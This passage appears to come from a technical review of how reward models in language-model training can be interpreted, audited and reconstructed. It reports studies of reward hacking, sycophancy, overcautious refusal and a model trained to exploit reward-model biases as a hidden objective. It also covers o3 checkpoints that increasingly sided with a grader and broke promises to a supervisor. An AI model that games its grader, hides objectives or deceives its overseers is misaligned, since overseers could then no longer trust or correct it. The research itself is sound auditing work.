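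A modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that the main signal subtracts 0.2 from an answer's reward for flattery and the feedback signal adds 0.4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the reward by 0.04. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of flattery fall to a quarter of their original value in the first case and rise by about half in the second.

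OpenAI traced the problem by reviewing what had changed in the update, and called its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. Before the launch, its standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

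Neither account mentions examining a reward model's internals. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a network trained on human comparisons or from a language model applying written criteria.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The unjustified edge of 0.3 in the first example would be almost invisible in an accuracy test. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both types of answers, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The edge can affect the ranking only when exactly one of the two answers is of the favoured type, which is the case in 18% of pairs. It reverses the order in about 8% of those. People are nearly evenly divided on the reversed pairs, so each reversal lowers the chance of matching a label by only about 7 percentage points. The total loss is

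$$0.18\times0.08\times0.07\approx0.001,$$

or 0.1 percentage points. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy would be about ten times as large. Yet the same edge triples the share of the favoured type at a KL divergence of 10, and raises it to 69% at the optimum for $\beta=0.1$.

Suppose another reward model adds or subtracts 0.3 at random for every answer. It loses about 1.2 points of accuracy, roughly ten times as much, but its errors don't favour either type, so training leaves each type's share unchanged. Choosing between the two models by accuracy would select the one with the consistent bias.

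Average measures still give some indication of how well a reward model will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand it about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. But all of those reward models learned from the same gold model's labels, so they may have had similar errors.

To check whether a property consistently raises the score, a developer could edit only that property in samples from the current policy, as in the rewriting tests, and compare the scores. They should compare the highest scores as well as the averages, and express the gaps as multiples of $\beta$.

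## Reading the learned reward out of trained policies

Developers often release a policy but keep its reward model private, which prevents outside researchers from testing the reward model on edited answers. Because training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, researchers have tried to infer the reward from the policy. Most attempts use small policies trained on a known reward, so that researchers can measure how much the recovered reward differs from the original.

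### Why many rewards fit one policy

The implicit reward described earlier, $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's, leaves out a constant for each prompt, and its scale depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time. The gap in reward is then $\beta\log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. This means the reward model predicted that people would choose the first answer 90% of the time if the developer used $\beta=1$, but only 55% of the time if the developer used $\beta=0.1$. Without knowing $\beta$, someone comparing the two policies can't tell a strong preference from a slight one that training magnified.

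When training stops short of the optimum, the log ratio also depends on the training algorithm and on which answers it happened to sample.

Even with an optimal policy, researchers can infer the reward only for the prompts they test. For example, a reward that penalises insults in every language produces the same policy on English prompts as one that penalises them only in English. If two properties always occur together in the sampled answers, the samples can't show which one the reward favoured. Preference labels have the same problem when the longer answer is also the more informative one.

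### Probing for a known reward

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to read a reward from a policy's activations. They trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a reward based on VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for each text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, so the correct value of every word was known.

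They then picked the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most and passed their activations through sparse autoencoders. For each rated word, they measured how far the activations moved when the word replaced a neutral one, as when "great" replaces "okay" in "That movie was okay". They trained a linear regression probe to predict this distance from the activations, and used its predictions to estimate the reward the policy had learned for each word.

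| Policy | Rank correlation with the true ratings | Positive words with the right sign (%) | Negative words with the right sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4 | 84.2 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Only the highest of the three values, 0.093, differed significantly from zero, and it means that the probe ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly.

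The probe predicts the signs much better, but the researchers had supplied them. Distances are never negative, so they multiplied the distance by −1 for negative words before training the probe. The probe therefore learned to separate positive from negative words, which it could probably do in a language model never trained with a reward. Only the sizes of its predictions could show what the policy had learned about individual words, and the low correlations cast doubt on those sizes.

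The sign accuracies and the correlations are also hard to reconcile. If half the words were positive and half negative, a probe with these accuracies would reach a correlation of about 0.30 to 0.37, even if it ordered the words within each group at random. The correlations may have been computed on words that mostly share one sign.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the policies had not learned the exact ratings, since the probe did worse on words the policies rarely wrote. This is plausible because the reward was only a total for the whole text. A policy can earn a high total by using more positive words without learning that "great" is worth slightly more than "loved". But the distance between two activations may also be a poor measure of learned reward, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

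In a second experiment, they tuned four models on preference pairs, once to be helpful and harmless and once to be toxic. Another language model wrote harmless and harmful versions of the same texts, and a probe classified them as rewarded or penalised with at least 99.8% accuracy for every model.

This figure is almost no evidence about the reward. For the models tuned to be toxic, the researchers swapped the labels, so that harmful texts counted as rewarded. But swapping the labels can't change the accuracy of a logistic regression, because reversing the signs of all its weights gives a probe that is equally accurate on the swapped labels. A probe on a harmless model would be just as accurate if someone mistakenly assumed that training had rewarded toxicity. The probe detects a difference between harmful and harmless texts, but the researcher chooses which kind to label as rewarded.

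The paper does not run the same probe on the models before tuning, which would be the right control. This control matters because, as the work on frozen models showed, chat models separate safe from unsafe answers very well without further training on the labels. The paper's baseline is a regression with random weights, and it covers only the word ratings. In an appendix, Marks and colleagues compare autoencoder features before and after tuning on film reviews. They sampled 50 features from each model, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions about films after tuning, compared with 13 before. They acknowledge that the descriptions are unreliable because all the sample texts were film reviews.

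In a small but more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4 pick out features that seemed relevant to the sentiment reward, then removed those features while the policies wrote new text. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for one policy and from 1.95 to 1.69 for another, and stayed at 1.43 for the third. The policies apparently use some of these features, though removing random features might also lower the reward.

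### Probes before and after training

Sinha and colleagues did probe the models before tuning. They used six methods to tune three models on versions of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Of these, PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn directly from preference pairs, and KTO learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. The table shows how accurately a linear probe separates chosen from rejected answers at each model's best layer.

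| Training | SmolLM3-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

Probes on the untuned models were already right 77–89% of the time, and training with PPO left this unchanged. High probe accuracy on a tuned policy is therefore not evidence that the policy learned the preference from its reward. The untuned models were public chat models, so they had probably already learned something about preferences. The PPO training may also have been too light to change the models much, since their scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, stayed close to those of the untuned models.

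The gains from GRPO and KTO are large, but they may partly reflect the data. Each method's probe used the version of the dataset made for that method, and KTO's version is unpaired. Differences between versions can't explain why GRPO did so much better than PPO, because those two shared one. The policies had also trained on the same dataset as the probes, so the probes might have detected which answers training had reinforced, rather than a preference that would apply to new answers.

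Probe accuracy also did not always track the quality of a model's answers. ORPO cut the Llama model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, yet a probe could still identify the chosen answer 78.6% of the time, so a policy can contain information about which answers people prefer without writing such answers. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy on Llama and Qwen while their MT-Bench scores rose slightly.

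To find out why the methods differ, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that use one set of features to reconstruct the activations of two models. Features that matter in only one of the models should show what tuning added or removed. They conclude that DPO rotates features the two models share, while ORPO weakens them. However, about 95% of the crosscoders' features were never active, so the crosscoders may describe the models poorly.

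### Where training changed the network

Another approach is to look for the layers where preference training had its effect. The layer-by-layer patching in *Alignment is Localized*, which pointed to the middle of the network, copied activations from the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model. On 80 preference pairs from Anthropic, it measured the change in

$$\log p(\text{chosen}) - \log p(\text{rejected}).$$

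The largest effects came from around layer 8 of 16. The paper concludes that preference training acts through a small part of the network.

The evidence for this is weak. The chat model has had further training that the base model hasn't, including training to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate preferences. The changes are also implausibly large. Copying one layer changed the log-probability difference by about 160 on average, which at $\beta=0.1$ would correspond to a reward gap of 16 points. Activations from another model may make some texts much less likely, especially long ones, regardless of whether people prefer them.

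Layer 8 also stood out in a regression of the effect of copying on the distance between the two models' activations. But its coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at that layer went with a smaller effect. One would expect the opposite if the difference between the models encoded the preference.

The paper also reports that the four main directions of variation in a layer's activations reproduced the whole effect. It gives their share of the total variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the second figure is right, the result is unsurprising, because the four directions would account for nearly all the variation in the layer.

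Better experiments might confirm that preference training acts in the middle layers, but this would not show which reward the model learned, because training for honesty and training for long-windedness could both change layer 8.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain what a policy writes, without using the policy's activations. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters that they had trained against a toxicity classifier. They attached a new linear reward head to a frozen language model and trained the head to score non-toxic text, which represented the trained policy, above toxic text, which represented the policy before training.

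The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The paper's abstract describes this as accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the test used only toxicity labels. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original classifier. The paper presents this as a success, but a faithful copy would make the same mistakes as the original and so have the same accuracy.

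The choice of texts probably explains the difference. The researchers used "perfect demonstrations", with toxic text on one side and non-toxic text on the other. Real policies differ much less before and after training. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the larger model gave toxic answers 23.7% of the time before training and 22.2% after. Sorting the texts by toxicity also relied on knowing which property the reward measured, so an auditor without that knowledge could not do it. When the texts mixed toxic and non-toxic elements, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%.

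Joselowitz and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards in their intended use, by training new policies with them. These policies gave toxic answers about as often as policies trained with the original reward. For the smaller model, the rate was 6.2% with the recovered reward and 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, the rates were 22.3% and 22.2%.

The same experiments show how poorly behaviour determines a reward. Training the reward head for 60 epochs gave 60 different versions. Eight classified the sentences about equally well, but some heavily penalised toxic text and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variation as a strength because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. But the policy had learned from a single classifier, so the variation comes from missing information, not from different people. Some of the variation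 isn't a real difference, since adding a constant to all scores turns a penalty on toxic text into a bonus for non-toxic text.

### Comparing the policy with its starting point

Beigi and colleagues avoid sorting the texts by hand. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and train a network to guess which answer came from the trained one. If all five answers are equally likely to be the one from the trained policy beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is answer $y_i$ as

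$$\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_0(y_j\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side follows from the formula for the ideal policy, because the unknown factor $Z(x)$ cancels. A network that guesses as well as possible must therefore have learned $r/\beta$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose that a policy apologises in 60% of its answers after training, up from 20% before. Given one apologetic and one unapologetic answer, one from each policy, the apologetic answer comes from the trained policy with probability

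$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx 0.86.$$

The gap in the recovered score is the difference between the two log ratios, $\log 3-\log 0.5\approx 1.8$ points, and it gives the same probability.

In tests with five known reward models, the recovered scores had Spearman rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores. The paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 for all five, but only one reached that. The recovered scores ranked 84–88% of pairs in the same order as the originals. Agreement was lowest for ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt.

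Policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons against the original trained policies, where 50% would mean that a judge saw no difference. In the experiment reported in the most detail, the starting policy scored 2.15 on the original reward, the original trained policy 4.55, and the policy trained on the recovered reward 4.41, which is about 94% of the original gain. The two trained policies were less similar when measured by KL divergence. The starting policy's divergence from the original trained policy was 0.046, and the new policy's was 0.024, about half as much.

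These tests all measure agreement on answers like those used to recover the reward. They can't show how the recovered reward would score unusual answers, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

The method also attributes every change in behaviour to the reward, which would be a mistake for the arithmetic policy in the previous section that learned to follow wrong hints. A reward reconstructed from that policy's answers to prompts with wrong hints would favour agreement with the user's mistakes, which describes the policy accurately but not the original reward. This may not matter to an auditor who mainly wants to predict the policy's behaviour, but it matters to one who wants to know whether the reward model or the training is at fault.

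### Splitting the recovered reward into features

The recovered reward is a network with an ordinary linear head, so Beigi and colleagues can split it into sparse autoencoder features, as described earlier. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, they compute each feature's average contribution to the score on a set of answers that scored high for bad reasons. They keep the features whose average is more than two standard deviations above normal.

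For a policy with a length bias, they found 22 such features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For an overcautious policy, they found 19 features for stock refusals, hedging and references to safety. The combined contribution of these features identified hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward score alone.

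Beigi and colleagues also retrained the policies with a reward that penalised these features. The overcautious policy went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. This is better evidence that the features relate to overcaution than their labels are.

The hacked examples indicate what to look for, although the paper describes these features as discovered without such guidance. Someone has to recognise the problem first and collect perhaps 100 to 500 examples of it, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The method can explain a known bias but is not designed to find an unknown one.

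### An audit with a planted objective

A blind test better measures whether auditors can find something unknown. Anthropic ran one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers wrote documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained a language model on these documents. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases, and it also exploited the rest, which it had only read about.

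Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of that data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not uncover the objective.

This suggests that access beyond ordinary conversation helps a great deal. It does not show how much the network's internals contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Only one team lacked this access, so skill or luck may also have played a part. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, since the training data contained written descriptions of every bias. When a policy picks up a bias from a reward model's scores, there are no such documents to find.

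In December 2025, researchers released an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B so that people outside Anthropic can test auditing methods on a model with a known objective.

### Learning a preference or aiming for the score

The model in Anthropic's exercise differs from most of the policies discussed so far because it used its beliefs about reward models to decide how to behave. Ordinary training could produce a policy that writes long answers only because they were reinforced. That policy would keep writing them even if it learned that graders now preferred short ones, while a policy that aims for a high score would switch.

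Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's outputs, including a reward model. Like the Anthropic researchers, they change these beliefs by training the model on synthetic documents.

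They fine-tune two copies of a model. One reads that graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another, and the other copy reads the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents must describe both the grader and the users, because a model that reads only about the grader might assume users want the same thing. In early trials with documents about only one party, models trained to please a particular party made this kind of inference, so the test could not distinguish between them.

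Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to overcome this. So a small positive value does not prove that a model mainly seeks reward, and changes between versions of one model are more reliable than single values.

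They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks.

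The largest effect involved honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, although using it is the only way to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading about the two parties' wishes.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty (%) | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished (%) | Difference in log odds |
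|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents had most of their effect when they said the grader wanted honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

The effect also appears in a model's internal representations, not only in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that used probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represents easily exploited training environments differently from others. Steering its activations against the representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is causal evidence that a policy can use an internal representation of its grader.

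Reward-seeking complicates every method of recovering a reward from behaviour, because the recovered reward would reflect the model's current prediction of what graders want. For example, a reward reconstructed from the late o3 checkpoint's answers will favour keeping promises if the checkpoint predicts that graders want honesty, and breaking them if it predicts that graders want finished tasks. New information could change that prediction without any further reinforcement learning.

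We don't know how far this applies to policies trained on human preferences. The o3 documents described an automatic code grader, and coding tasks often contain clues about what the grader checks, such as visible unit tests. A policy trained with a reward model for chat gets fewer such clues. Repeating the experiment on successive checkpoints of an RLHF run, with documents about answer length or agreement with the user, would show whether the policy has acquired fixed habits or follows its beliefs about the reward model.

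## Whether reward models are easier to interpret than policies

An auditor who has the reward model can examine it directly to learn what training favoured, rather than inferring a reward from the policy's behaviour. Several researchers argue that reward models are also easier to interpret than policies.

### The case for reward models

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) suggest in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that an agent's objective is often simpler than its way of achieving it. In an example they borrow from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that the friend will get there. They expect the gap in complexity to widen, because agents will become more capable while human objectives stay much the same.

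They also argue that if a trained policy behaves badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault, and inspecting the reward helps to tell which. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) adds that training a policy just to test a reward can be very expensive.

Nadaf argues that reward models of text are easier to interpret than policies. The researcher has to explain one number instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens. The architecture supplies the direction $w_r$, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one, and every preference pair provides two texts to compare.

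The first two advantages are smaller than they look. If a policy only has to choose between two words, the difference between their scores is also one number, which the output matrix reads along a fixed direction. Reward models have a real advantage with longer answers. The log probability that a policy gives to an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

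so explaining why it wrote a 200-token answer means explaining 200 predictions, each with its own hidden state. A reward model gives the finished answer one score from one hidden state.

A reward model's single score also gives an auditor less information than a policy's text, which may reveal a habit that nobody was looking for. The reward model only scores the texts that someone thinks of giving it. The two answers in a preference pair also usually differ in many ways at once, which is a problem for activation patching.

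The advantage of being able to find a reward model's flaws before training a policy on it is harder to dispute. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should understand a reward model before they scale up reinforcement learning against it, while they can still collect new data or retrain it. At OpenAI, they tried this on reward models trained on the preferences of two groups, people similar to ChatGPT's users and experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

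The ARGO method searches for a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) that leads a language model to make the same choices as the reward model. One language model proposes rubrics, and a second uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that produce judgements closest to the reward model's preference probabilities. For the ordinary users' reward model, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs.

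One of the best rubrics for that model valued concrete output highly, even with "minor inaccuracies", and favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it. The experts' rubrics put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. The groups had compared different prompts and answers, so their tastes don't explain all of the difference. In another test, a reward model for web pages preferred a page with a better layout but broken buttons.

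These findings are plausible and required no access to the network's internals. But a rubric with 76% accuracy gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Some of the agreement would probably occur with any sensible rubric, because the judge has its own preferences. Adding, say, a confident but wrong list of names to an answer would test whether the reward model actually rewards what the rubric describes.

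### The case against

The network under the reward head is an ordinary language model. Skywork's 8B reward model has the same 32 layers as the Llama model it started from, and an explanation of its scores has to account for what those layers compute.

This also weakens the argument from simple objectives. Checking that a car has reached the airport is easy, but to check that a legal argument is sound, a reward model needs much of the knowledge needed to write one. As policies improve, their reward models have to judge harder answers, so the reward models may well grow more complex too.

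Mechanistic studies have not so far shown that reward models are clearly easier to interpret than policies. In Nadaf's experiments, attribution did not predict the effects of patching, and Riggs and Brinkmann's autoencoder fitted the deepest layer they tried worse than the earlier ones. Neither result shows that policies are easier to interpret, because attribution and patching also agree only loosely in language models, and Riggs and Brinkmann studied a single, fairly weak reward model.

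Access is a bigger obstacle. Nadaf points out that the leading labs keep their reward models closed, which rules out any method that needs the weights. The labs also keep the weights of their best policies closed, but anyone can query those policies. Beigi and colleagues reconstruct rewards from behaviour partly because reward models are closed.

Fully understanding a reward model would not be enough to predict how a policy trained on it behaves. The policy can learn to follow users' hints even if the reward only ever favoured correct answers, or it can learn to aim for whatever it predicts the grader will score highly.

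Riggs raised a different objection to his own line of work. Instead of finding an honesty feature in a reward model and training a policy to score well on it, researchers might find the honesty feature in the policy and switch it on. Anthropic had done something similar with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers held one feature at a high value. If this worked for every trait people want, reward models would be unnecessary.

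There are reasons to doubt that steering a policy's features would capture human preferences. Holding a feature at a fixed value has the same effect on every prompt, but people want a blunt answer to some questions and a gentle one to others. A policy may also represent both honesty and kindness without representing how much of one people would give up for the other, which preference labels are supposed to supply. Steering also works unevenly. Gilg and colleagues found that adding a preference direction almost completely changed one model's choices but barely affected another's.

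### What simple environments showed

Researchers first tried to interpret learned rewards in games and small grid worlds, where they knew the true reward and could check their explanations against it.

In one of Michaud and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 image and receives a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. They then computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would alter the prediction most.

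The true rule needs the first image to locate the goal, but the network was sensitive almost entirely to the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block was visible after the move and 0 otherwise. Edited images supported the guess:

- With the goal block deleted, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With goals in both corners and the agent covering one of them, it gave a reward close to 0.
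- With many goal blocks, it gave a large negative reward.

This faulty reward still trained a good policy, even in a new environment with two goals. The reward values there were wrong, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, but reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. The shortcut would fail badly if the agent could remove all the goals by touching an object.

The Atari experiments show the same difficulty. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the display. They don't report the ratio of the two returns, which is given in the last column of the table.

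| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 0.58 |

The Breakout reward relied on a sensible feature, yet it did no better by this measure than the Seaquest reward. Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier but didn't lower the ratio. So knowing what a reward depended on wasn't enough to predict how well a policy would do. Maps of this kind have similar limits for policies. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested explanations of Atari agents and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

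Jenner and Gleave tackled another difficulty, which is that a simple reward can look complicated. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, one can replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Over an episode the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the starting state (with $\Phi$ set to zero at the end). The policy has no influence on where it starts, so the change never affects which policy is best. Jenner and Gleave therefore searched for the $\Phi$ that made a reward easiest to read, for example by making most of its values close to zero.

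When Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple reward, the search recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preference comparisons were still noisy after the search, and Jenner and Gleave conclude that much of this noise is probably real error.

Reward models for chat largely avoid this ambiguity. If the whole answer counts as one step, the formula reduces to $r'=r-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which shifts the reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. This shift can't produce differences between those answers, so in this respect a chat reward model is easier to interpret than a grid-world reward.

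Michaud and colleagues' findings apply less readily to chat reward models. Length and bold type may be like the score display in Seaquest, since they accompany reward in training but are not what anyone wanted. Their method of forming a guess and testing it on edited inputs also applies, but it is harder to change only one feature of a text. Deleting a goal block leaves the rest of the image unchanged, while rewriting an answer usually changes it in several ways.

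### How much training still uses a scalar reward model

Developers who use Direct Preference Optimization don't train a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in the trained policy and a reference policy, so an auditor has to interpret both and has no simpler object to study. In 2024, Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* predicted that some people who regularly use RLHF would not know what a reward model was, but argued that reward models were valuable as a new way to audit language models.

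*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as sources of reward for reinforcement learning. Checkable rewards are common in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The program is easy to read, but it may still check the wrong thing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that most real tasks cannot be checked this way, and describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to them.

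Developers of several leading open models appear to be moving the same way. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe criteria resembling rubrics. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a generative reward model, which writes out its judgment, for tasks that are hard to check. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

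Scalar reward models remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the Bradley-Terry kind as the usual choice for preference tuning, and Sodhi and colleagues call reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF. But RLHF is now one of several training stages, and public documents don't show how much of a model's behaviour comes from each. So a method that works only on networks with a linear reward head can explain only part of what shapes a current policy, and that part may be shrinking.

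### Rewards designed to be readable

Developers can also design a reward model from the start so that people can read it. Early models of this kind used decision trees or logical rules, and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that such forms can reduce performance.

ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf tested, still uses a neural network, but its outputs are named ratings. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an ordinary 8B reward model and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from its final hidden state. A small network then weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem.

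Most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. If $w_i$ is the direction for rating $i$, $w_v$ the direction for verbosity and $g_i(x)$ the weight for prompt $x$, the final score is

$$R=\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,(w_i-\lambda_i w_v)\Big]\cdot h.$$

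For any one prompt, the bracketed term is just another reward head. ArmoRM names the directions that make up this head, but $h$ still comes from the original, unexplained reward model.

The design did not visibly reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the reward model it started from scored 83.6. It did better on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and slightly worse on ordinary ones (96.9 against 99.4). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings in eight datasets and preference pairs in ten.

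It is less certain that each rating measures the quality it is named for. The correlations with verbosity suggest that several ratings partly measured the same thing before the correction, and a correlation removed on one dataset may reappear on another. Overlap also makes the weights hard to interpret. If the ratings for helpfulness and correctness rose and fell together, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give nearly the same scores as weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the weights wouldn't show which quality mattered.

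Later work sometimes assumes that ArmoRM's ratings measure the qualities they are named after. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on mixtures of these ratings, then evaluates the policies on five ratings, three of which it left out of training. A gain on one of those three might show that the policy learned something general, or only that the rating overlaps with those used in training.

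Rubrics take the naming further by scoring every criterion separately. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one language model writes criteria for a prompt and another decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 scores $4/6$. Anyone can see which criterion cost it points.

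A language model still judges each criterion, and it is as hard to interpret as a policy. Its written explanation may not help much either. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to match the typical verdicts of several stronger models. This stage of training rewards correct final fields in a valid format but leaves the written reasoning unsupervised, so it doesn't directly reward explanations that match how the judge reached its verdict.

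Gaebler and colleagues built the largest readable reward described here. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Each criterion is meant to measure the amount of a single behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback, for instance, are separate criteria rather than two ends of one scale.

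The readable weights revealed the unwanted reward for sycophancy in Gemma's version, and changing other weights changed the policies in the expected direction. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the one on liberal arguments moved all three policies to the right, including on political topics left out of training. Readable weights did not remove the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a higher weight on fulfilling requests made the policies more helpful but also more harmful.

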